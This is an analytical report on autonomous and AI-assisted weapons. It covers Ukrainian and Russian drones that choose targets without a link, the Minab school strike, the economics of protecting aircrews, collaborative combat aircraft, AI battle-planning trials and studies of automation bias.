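In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a much clearer case to New Scientist. He said that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". People chose the area and switched on the mode, after which the drones had no link to anyone and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed."

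If he meant this literally, the software only had to detect people and vehicles, which is far easier than recognising a valid target. It did not have to tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. An army could justify using such software only in a place where it was sure that everyone was an enemy fighter.

The only published result is that pilots who later flew other drones over the area concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim originates with Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack on people. Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, where officials said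 the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. He therefore had a commercial reason to advertise the technology, but he was also describing something that official policy forbids, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

The result can't be turned into a hit rate, because anywhere from one to ten of the drones could have hit something. The soldiers may have been in the truck, or several drones may have dived at the same person. If one drone hit each soldier and another hit the truck, three of the ten succeeded, which is no better than an ordinary FPV unit achieved under manual control that year.

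The army could have tested whether autonomy helped by sending ten piloted drones over similar ground on the same day, but nobody has reported such a comparison. The test was apparently a one-off. One academic quoted by New Scientist inferred from this that it must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better, but legal worries or unreliable software would explain the lack of further tests just as well.

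Jamming is a plausible motive, since it was the main cause of failure for Jajcay's FPV team, which began flying in the same region that year. Staffing is less plausible, because pilots still had to fly out afterwards to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 drones that intercept other aircraft, according to an earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026). He is keeping people involved for now, but only at the last step.

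### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood and simple parts, and an operator normally flies it by radio. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian specialists began describing a version that has a camera and a small computer but no antenna or satellite navigation. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, explained in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that it navigates by camera, flies to a designated point and looks for a target there. On 3 July, he warned that Russia had begun using this version on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

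Three days later, a group of about six Molniyas attacked a gas station in the city. The fullest account comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. Russian operators had programmed the drones to fly to that gas station, where the software was supposed to choose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that one drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

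The evidence that nobody was piloting the drone is fairly strong. The drones in the group had no antennas and were not transmitting. Control by fibre-optic cable could explain both facts, but according to Beskrestnov, Russia was still testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

The evidence that software was choosing the target is more indirect. Ukrainian investigators said that the computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, was not encrypted. They found stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts were its own. But the wrecks Ukrainian officials showed reporters were from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided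 Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Drones flying together probably carried the same software, but it is unknown whether the one that killed the three people had recognised a propane tank, or anything else, before it hit the building.

How much the software was free to choose is also debatable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they had also selected a particular gas station. If the drone could attack only the tanks there, the Pentagon's directive might class it as semi-autonomous because a person had picked a specific group of targets. If it would have attacked any propane tank it found after drifting off course, it was autonomous. The classification therefore depends on limits in the code that the investigators have not described publicly.

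The three people died because the drone hit an obstacle, not because it misidentified them. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building, or seen people and turned away. But pilots also hit obstacles, and some don't want to spare civilians. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* describes another Molniya that struck a moving car so precisely that someone was probably steering the drone.

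The motive for flying without a radio link is clear, since it left Ukrainian forces no signal to jam or detect. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov wrote. Jamming explains why the drone navigated by camera. But the gas station was a fixed target that the Russians had picked before launch, so jamming doesn't explain why software had to choose anything at the end, except perhaps to correct the drone's aim by the last few dozen metres.

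The military gain is doubtful. The drone missed, and some of the others failed to explode. By 9 July Ukraine had used interceptor drones to shoot down an AI-equipped Molniya despite its immunity to jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Talk of mass deployment also calls for some caution. Euromaidan Press puts Russian launches in the Zaporizhzhia direction at up to ten Molniyas a day, including the ordinary kind, whereas Beskrestnov says Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month across the whole front. Neither figure separately counts drones with the new software.

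### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until that summer, said that Ukraine was testing weapons that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Very little else is public, and he has not said which drones these are, what their users set in advance, or what the drones hit. Meduza writes that no one has reported any deaths from the tests, while Gizmodo writes only that there were no civilian casualties. If the drones send back no video, Ukraine itself may not know whether anyone was killed or hurt.

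An army would probably want such weapons in Crimea. Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'* (2026) covers a June interview in which Fedorov said that drones were cutting the peninsula's supply routes, and that his ministry had contracted 300 percent more medium-range strike drones in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025. He did not say that any of those drones chose their own targets. But if the targets are supply trucks beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable, the tests concern the situation where the jamming argument for autonomy is strongest.

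Fedorov has also given protecting drone operators as a reason for autonomy. In July 2025 he told RBC-Ukraine that Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian drone operators, and that he wanted operators to be able to fly a battlefield drone from any city in Ukraine, with full autonomy to follow. He described the same sequence a year later, in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. Remote control is enough to protect operators, since someone flying a drone from Lviv is out of reach of most of the people hunting for pilots near the front.

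Fedorov's account does not show whether the tests produced any gain, because he does not say how many drones Ukraine launched, how many hit something, or how a piloted drone would have done on the same routes.

### Minab, where people approved the targets

In the American and Israeli war on Iran, by contrast, people kept the decision to strike. Small Wars Journal describes the usual American arrangement as one in which AI may help detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a person has authority over the decision to engage. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

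Press accounts that cite American officials give several explanations. Some blame outdated intelligence, which would mislead both a person and a program. Others say that people ignored warnings, which would mean that someone had the right information. A third explanation is that staff relied too heavily on AI. These explanations are compatible, since an old record could have entered the system, the software could have passed it on, and a busy reviewer could have approved it.

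Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, as The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

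The US used AI here for speed and mass. Jamming and reach don't explain the choice, since the school was a fixed target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so this average gives an idea of the workload but doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. US forces struck a very large number of targets quickly without giving up human approval, but how much that approval was worth in Minab depends on what the reviewer saw and had time to question.

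A strike planned this way should leave a target file, the images analysts used and a record of who approved what. Investigators can therefore find out which explanation is right, even if the public can't yet.

### What remains after an attack without a link

A piloted drone sends video to its operator throughout the flight, so a recording survives when the drone blows up. Ukraine's system of points for confirmed strikes depends on such recordings. A drone without a link has to keep its video on board, where the warhead usually destroys it if the attack succeeds. Small Wars Journal points out that there may then be no operator logs or video to review.

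The army that launched the drone therefore learns little from it. Someone can fly over the area later and count the wrecked trucks, as the Ukrainians did in 2024, but the wrecks don't show what else the software evaluated as targets, or how close it came to selecting an ambulance. If a drone simply disappears, it may have found no target, dived at a tree stump, flown into a wall or carried a dud warhead. Each of these faults needs a different repair, and the engineers can't tell which one occurred.

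This matters most for wrong targets, because an army needs to observe many attacks to establish that mistakes are rare. Suppose each attack has the same independent chance of going against a wrong target. If an army watched ten attacks and saw no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 2 percent, it would have to watch about 150 attacks without a mistake. The ten quadcopters of 2024 would have been far too few to show this, even if somebody had filmed all of them.

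An army could send a second drone to film the attack. But if that drone has a working video link, an operator could often have used it to approve the target, which removes much of the reason for letting software choose the target. A drone that stores its video and flies home needs no link, but it costs more than a one-way drone and has to survive the trip. Tests on a range are easier to film, but Jacques warned that the rate of false attacks depends on the surroundings.

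The surviving physical evidence comes disproportionately from failures, because a drone whose warhead doesn't explode can leave an intact computer instead of fragments. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Molniyas that Russian engineers can't recover, so they may know more about some of the software's failures than its makers do. Russia seems to have anticipated these inspections. Beskrestnov reported that the AI-equipped Molniya shot down in July had a separate circuit meant to destroy the drone when someone opened its top cover.

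The lack of a record also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted. He also argues that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably in those conditions is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law requires intent. He is right about the last seconds of the flight, but the decisions before launch can leave more evidence, since somebody has to choose the area, load the terrain images and specify the kinds of target. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators say they recovered some of this information. They can use it to ask who sent armed drones to a gas station in a city, but not to establish whether the software detected the three people before the drone exploded.

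## Loss, staffing and cost records on protecting one's own forces

A drone has no crew aboard to be killed when it crashes. Force protection, which means keeping one's own personnel from being killed, wounded or captured, is one of the oldest reasons for building uncrewed aircraft. Whether it is also a reason to let software choose targets depends on where the operators are and what threats can reach them.

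### Aircrew over defended territory

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The Soviets tried Powers in public and held him until 1962, when they exchanged him for a Soviet spy. That October a missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson.

By then the US Air Force was converting a target drone, the Ryan Firebee, into a reconnaissance aircraft. From 1964 to 1975 these drones photographed China and North Vietnam, mostly along routes that planners had set before launch. William Wagner's history of the programme, *Lightning Bugs and Other Reconnaissance Drones* (1982), records 3,435 missions. The Air Force lost more than 500 drones to all causes, or about one for every six or seven missions. At that rate, a crewed aircraft would have had less than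 a 1 in 20 chance of surviving 20 missions. China displayed the wrecks of several drones in Beijing but had no pilot to put on trial, and the flights continued.

These drones carried cameras, so using them kept pilots out of danger without automating any decision to fire. When the Air Force launched a missile from a modified Firebee in a 1971 test, an operator aimed the missile using a television picture.

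Crews flying other missions over North Vietnam had no such substitute. The 591 American prisoners who came home in early 1973 were mostly aircrew, and their release had been a central issue in the peace talks. Even one prisoner can disrupt a campaign. After the Islamic State captured a Jordanian pilot in Syria in December 2014, the United Arab Emirates stopped flying strike missions because it doubted that the United States could rescue downed Emirati pilots. It resumed them in February 2015. By contrast, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard, and he called off a retaliatory strike.

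Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, and both crew members ejected. The United States sent 21 aircraft to rescue the pilot in a seven-hour operation, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. deployed ‘armada’ with more than 150 aircraft to recover downed aviator* (2026). The 155 aircraft that Bondar and Mande mention went to rescue the weapons officer. He evaded Iranian forces for about two days with a broken back, as he recounts in Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026), before 92 troops went in to get him. Iranian television had broadcast an offer of a reward, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

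The 155 aircraft included 64 fighters and 48 tankers, and some circled elsewhere to mislead the Iranians about where the missing man was. US forces had been averaging about 270 flights a day over Iran, so the search for one man took the equivalent of more than half a day's flights. Trump said the rescue attempt could have left "100 dead, as opposed to one or two".

The rescues also cost aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran by early October. Of these, 49 were drones and 32 had crews. Fourteen of the crewed aircraft were destroyed:

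| Cause | Crewed aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|
| Enemy fire | 3 (an F-15E, an A-10 attack aircraft and an Apache helicopter) |
| Friendly fire | 3 (F-15Es over Kuwait) |
| US forces destroyed them during rescue operations | 6 (two transport aircraft and four light helicopters) |
| Crashes not attributed to enemy fire | 2 (a tanker and a naval helicopter) |

US forces therefore destroyed twice as many of their own crewed aircraft during rescues as the enemy shot down. They blew up the two transports, which were stranded in Iran, because of the sensitive equipment on board.

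Even so, they recovered all eight people from the four lost F-15Es, according to an earlier version of the count by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The deadliest loss on the list was the tanker that crashed in Iraq, killing all six crew members. An uncrewed strike aircraft would not have saved them, because the tankers that refuel strike aircraft have their own crews.

Uncrewed vehicles can also make it less dangerous to rescue the pilots of crewed aircraft. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and the military has not yet established why. A drone boat helped rescue the pilot, as one had helped rescue an Apache crew in June, according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 crashes near Strait of Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat* (2026).

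### What it takes to replace a pilot

*The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots* (2019), a RAND report by Michael Mattock, Beth Asch and colleagues, estimated that training a pilot to a basic standard cost about $5.6 million for the F-16 or F-15E, $10.2 million for the F-35A and $10.9 million for the F-22, in 2018 dollars. Training a pilot for the C-17, a transport aircraft, cost $1.1 million. Much of the difference comes from the cost of flying the aircraft during training.

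These figures understate the cost of losing an experienced pilot, because they cover only the training of a newly qualified one. But even $10 million is about a ninth of the price of an F-35, so training costs alone are a weak reason to remove the pilot from the aircraft.

The time needed to replace pilots is a stronger reason to protect them. GAO reported in 2018 that training someone to lead combat missions in a fighter takes about five years. A government at war can increase its defence budget in weeks, but spending more on each trainee doesn't shorten the training. Training more pilots at once requires experienced pilots as instructors, and they would also be needed at the front.

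Replacement aircraft are also slow to arrive. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* estimates that a new fighter takes two to three years from order to delivery, with a supply chain sized for about 150 aircraft a year. The wait could be far longer after heavy losses in a war with China.

The war with Iran didn't test this argument, because the United States lost aircraft but recovered the F-15E crews. A war in which it lost dozens of pilots a month would be a much better test, but the United States hasn't fought one since its military began flying armed drones.

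### Reapers over Yemen and Iran

The MQ-9 Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven, remotely piloted aircraft that carries cameras and missiles. It was designed for places where the enemy had few air defences. The United States lost more than 20 Reapers in its campaigns against the Houthis in Yemen in 2024 and 2025, according to *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com.

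Reaper losses against Iran were higher. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), citing The Washington Post, puts them at 45 by 13 August, or about a quarter of the fleet. A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million depending on its equipment, so 45 cost between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of all American equipment losses in the war up to 1 August at $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion.

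Nobody was aboard the 45 Reapers, so their loss led to no prisoners and required no rescue on the scale of April's. They did not necessarily save 45 crews, because commanders would have sent crewed aircraft on fewer of those missions, or had them fly higher, faster and with escorts.

The Air Force responded by asking for more Reapers. Its chief of staff called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*, and a Senate committee wants the fleet to grow again after it fell from 182 to about 135. But the service also wants something cheaper to lose. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi told reporters in September, "We are going through them at a rate that is concerning to us."

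Niemi said the Air Force plans to buy at least 180 of a successor to the MQ-9A at about $10 million each, before sensors and weapons, and will accept an aircraft that is less likely to survive. In its solicitation for the new drone, the Pentagon called reliance on crewed or uncrewed aircraft costing more than $30 million "unsustainable" against cheap air defences, according to Defense Daily's *DIU And Air Force Collaborating On MQ-9A Follow-On*. When an aircraft has no crew, its price is the main limit on how many losses a commander will accept.

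### The people behind one patrol

The Reaper's crew works on the ground, so "uncrewed" is a misleading word for the aircraft. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a control station, often in Nevada, and other crews relieve them so that the patrol can continue day and night. Filling both seats around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which would require more than eight people at 40 hours each, even if nobody trained, attended a briefing or took leave. GAO reported in 2014 that the Air Force considered ten crews per patrol the right number and 8.5 the minimum.

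A patrol also needs mechanics, a team near the war zone to handle take-off and landing, and analysts to study the video. In 2011 the Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that it took 168 people to keep one Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 mission took fewer than 100 people but lasted only a few hours. In 2015 the Pentagon cut the number of daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because the crews were exhausted.

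If ten two-person crews serve a patrol that takes 168 people, they make up about an eighth of the total. Software that chose targets and fired would do some of those 20 people's work, but the patrol would still need its mechanics and most of the others. Software that helped analysts search video, or let one pilot watch over several aircraft in transit, could reduce staffing more without taking over any decision to fire. The limits on fan-out would still apply whenever two aircraft needed the pilot at once.

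### Drone crews near the front in Ukraine

Reaper pilots can be 10,000 kilometres from the target, while an FPV pilot in Ukraine is often within 10 or 20 kilometres, in reach of enemy artillery, glide bombs and drones. Crews also have to travel to their positions, bring up drones and batteries, and transmit radio signals that the enemy can detect. Fedorov has said that Russia formed the Rubicon unit to hunt Ukrainian crews. Ukraine also hunts Russian crews, and in 2025 its points scheme awarded more for killing a drone operator than an ordinary infantryman.

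Both armies evidently consider drone operators valuable targets, but neither publishes operator casualties separately, so outsiders can't calculate whether flying drones is safer than holding a trench. It probably is in most places, because infantry are closer to the enemy, though the difference may be small where a unit like Rubicon is active. Interviews with drone pilots are a poor guide to the death rate because they include only survivors.

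Ukraine's overall military losses are better documented, though estimates vary. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that it had suffered 500,000 to 600,000 casualties, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. The same month, Fedorov told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that 2 million people were wanted for avoiding mobilisation. An army this short of soldiers has a reason to use machines even where they perform somewhat worse than people.

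*War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that former defence minister Fedorov launched an "Army of Robots" in September 2026 to put machines in the deadliest battlefield roles. Units under Oleksandr Yabchanka began using one such machine, a ground robot with a machine-gun turret, in 2024. The gunner controls it with a tablet from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away, instead of being in the line of fire.

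The turret protects gunners but doesn't free them for other work, and Ukraine needs to do both. Holding the same front with fewer people would require each operator to run several machines, and staffing would then become a reason to automate the decision to fire.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force hopes to reduce the risk to fighter pilots with collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs, which are uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed fighters. It has chosen two designs for the first batch, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. A CCA can carry extra missiles, or fly ahead to find the enemy while the crewed fighter stays farther back.

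Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) would cost around $30 million, about a third as much as an F-35 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* gives a range of $5 million to $30 million.

| Aircraft | People aboard | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 | 1 | $90 million |
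| MQ-9 Reaper | 0 | $30–50 million |
| CCA | 0 | $5–30 million |
| Planned Reaper successor | 0 | $10 million, before sensors and weapons |

If a mission carries a 10 percent chance of losing the aircraft, the expected loss is $9 million for an F-35 and $3 million for a CCA at the top of its price range. The F-35 mission also carries a substantial risk that the pilot will be killed or captured, which few commanders would accept unless the target was vital. With a CCA, a commander could accept a 10 percent chance of losing the aircraft to draw fire or make an enemy reveal a missile battery.

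Kendall has argued for tactics that assume some CCAs will be lost. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) likewise predicts that they will operate "right at the leading edge of combat". But if a CCA costs $30 million, it is no cheaper than a basic Reaper, and the Air Force already worries about losing 45 of those in under six months. Wargames also favoured cheaper aircraft, because large numbers of simple CCAs proved more useful in a Pacific war than a few sophisticated ones. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reported that Troy Meink, the current secretary, was leaning towards a less expensive second batch in autumn 2025.

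In May 2025 the Air Force announced a goal of more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*. Army Recognition describes that figure as an unfunded planning assumption and reports an April 2026 plan to buy more than 150 before fiscal year 2031.

The Air Force requested $996.5 million for 2027 to start buying CCAs but didn't say how many, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. At $30 million each, that would pay for 33 at most. The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026 but didn't disclose the size of its order. Anduril says its production line can deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*.

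Testing moved quickly in the second half of 2026. In July a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, the programme's first live shot (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). By September the FQ-42 was flying in formation with crewed fighters, but trials of the two working as a team were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). Rogoway reported on 30 November that a YFQ-42A had fired its first missile, from an internal weapons bay. Turkey and Australia have carried out similar firings with their own uncrewed jets.

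People remained in command of the weapons in these American tests. The Air Force said that earlier flights had checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". A successful shot on command shows that the aircraft can carry and release a missile, but not how well software would choose targets.

The software may change faster than the aircraft. The Air Force is buying it separately and can license it from any of six companies over six years, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force pays the full fee only if the software meets the needs of its combat users. A CCA that now acts only on command could therefore get software that lets it act without one, although Directive 3000.09 would require the Pentagon to approve most such uses first.

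### When protecting people means automating the decision to fire

A Reaper pilot in Nevada is equally safe whether a person or a program decides to fire. Automating that decision also doesn't protect the ground crews at risk, who launch, refuel and repair aircraft near the war. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 crewed aircraft as damaged but not destroyed, 15 of them in Iranian attacks on bases in Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Uncrewed aircraft at those bases would have needed ground crews too. Longer range would protect these crews better by letting them work farther from the enemy. The first CCAs have a combat radius of a little over 700 miles, so in many wars they would have to operate from bases that enemy missiles can reach.

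Ukrainian drone crews are in danger while they control a drone, because they have to stay in position for the whole flight and the radio link may reveal where they are. If the drone could find and choose a target alone, the crew could launch it and leave. Fedorov's plan to have pilots work from distant cities would also remove them from danger, and they would still choose the targets, provided the link to the drone holds. Neither approach protects the people who carry drones to the front and arm them. The case for automating target selection is therefore strongest where the enemy is hunting pilots and no reliable link can connect the drone to a pilot somewhere safe.

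A shortage of people is a separate reason for autonomy. A drone that chooses its own targets lets an army fly more missions when it has enough mechanics and launch crews but too few pilots. The gain is smaller when the army lacks soldiers of every kind, because an FPV team still needs its other members.

Losing contact with an uncrewed aircraft doesn't normally endanger anyone on its own side. If it turns back or crashes, the military loses the mission and perhaps the money spent on the aircraft. The danger is greater when friendly troops or pilots depend on the aircraft to defend them. If a CCA is escorting a crewed fighter and jamming cuts the link just as an enemy fires a missile at the fighter, the pilot could be killed while the CCA waits for a command. This situation is more like a ship's last-ditch defence, in which navies have accepted automatic fire for decades, than a planned strike.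 The threat to the pilot would justify letting the CCA shoot down the missile without a command, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the CCA search for targets on the ground.

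## Experiments and surveys on machine speed, human supervision and the use of force

An uncrewed jet should shoot down a missile without waiting for a command only if its software is faster than a person and rarely wrong. Experimenters have measured speed far more often than mistakes, and most of their trials test flying or planning rather than the decision to attack.

### AI pilots in simulators and in the air

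In August 2020, DARPA held a tournament in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5 to 0.

The conditions favoured the program. The simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent at every moment, which real sensors can't do. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. An uncrewed aircraft could take that risk in a real fight, so this advantage might carry over to combat. But the program never had to decide whether to attack, because the only other aircraft was always an enemy.

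DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16. The software first flew it in December 2022 and flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Programmers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA didn't say who won. Kendall, who was still Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons, although he had only seen how well it flew.

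In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, including one flight against a real Gripen. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft into position and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so.

These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres. That is an advantage for an uncrewed jet, because Thirtyacre's pilots did worse in dogfights when a satellite link delayed their commands by about a second. None of the trials tested whether software can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one with a broken transponder, which was the problem in the Patriot shootdowns.

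### Planning an attack in seconds

The US Air Force has tested planning speed in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers watch officers plan attacks, then write a tool to help them and compare how crews do with and without it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that, according to the Air Force, AI made planning seven times as fast in the first trial, in 2025, with no more mistakes than people made.

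The second trial took place in Las Vegas that July. Six companies and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff had produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, the software was about 120 times as fast overall and 400 times as fast per plan. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the speed-up at only 16-fold. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the task.

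The two accounts also differ on the quality of the plans. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software as about as accurate as people. It added that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Claude said that some of the AI plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Catching such errors requires an expert, who needs time to check the plans.

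If an officer needs one minute to check a plan, checking all ten AI plans brings the whole process to about 10 minutes instead of 16, and most of the speed-up is gone. If the officer stops at the first plan that works, and 70 percent of them do, the process takes about a minute and a half on average. Raising the share of plans that work to 97 percent would save about another 25 seconds, while making the software twice as fast would save 4 seconds.

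Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans during a battle, so the software also ranked them. A commander who looks only at the top three still chooses, but from a list the software has already narrowed.

In a third trial, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on larger problems, such as long-range attacks and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

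That comparison favors the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The release omits how many plans the Air Force scored and who judged them. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude had blamed some of the earlier bad plans on weather, so the 97 percent figure may not reflect one of the software's known weaknesses. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point.

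Results from 2026 are less specific. The Air Force ran a larger trial, called MASH, in May. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed a significant gain in speed, though analysis was still under way. A later DASH trial was more realistic, with a crew led by a Space Force officer and rules of engagement that changed partway through the scenario, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

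| Trial | What the software did | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA dogfights, 2020 | Flew and fought in a simulator | Nothing during the fight, but the opponent was always an enemy |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Flew a real jet in practice dogfights | Safety pilots could take over |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Flew a real jet and advised when to fire | The decision to fire |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Matched weapons to identified targets | Identifying the target and approving the plan |
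| DASH 3, 2025 | Planned whole operations | Choosing and approving the plan |

The planning trials show that an air force can save a lot of time while people still approve every attack. But faster planning also creates pressure to shorten the approval. If planning takes 19 minutes and approval takes 2, approval is about a tenth of the total time. Once planning takes 1 minute, approval is two-thirds of the total, and a commander who wants to go faster has little else to cut. The number of plans waiting for approval also grows, as it may have done before the strike on the school in Minab.

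### One operator and several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared three ways of dividing work between people and software. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. Depending on the round, they controlled the drones by hand, used software that waited for their consent, or used software that acted unless they objected. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95 percent of the time for the rest, and none of them knew in advance which they had. Software that waited for consent had clear performance advantages over the other two arrangements.

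This suggests that a human in the loop doesn't always make a small team of drones less effective. But the study is more than 20 years old, and four drones is far fewer than armed forces now want one person to run. Asking for consent would reduce effectiveness more with 40 drones, because the requests would pile up.

A veto has a different weakness because it depends on the operator noticing in time that something is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell allowed 30 seconds for a veto, but when operators overlooked a problem with a drone, it waited more than four minutes on average. Most of these delays did not involve vetoes, but an operator who took that long to notice a wrong target would be far too late to stop the attack.

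### Do people correct the machine or follow it?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults for it, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

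After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 10 or 7 seconds, depending on the difficulty, to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They said that the adviser had either finished extensive training and testing or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch.

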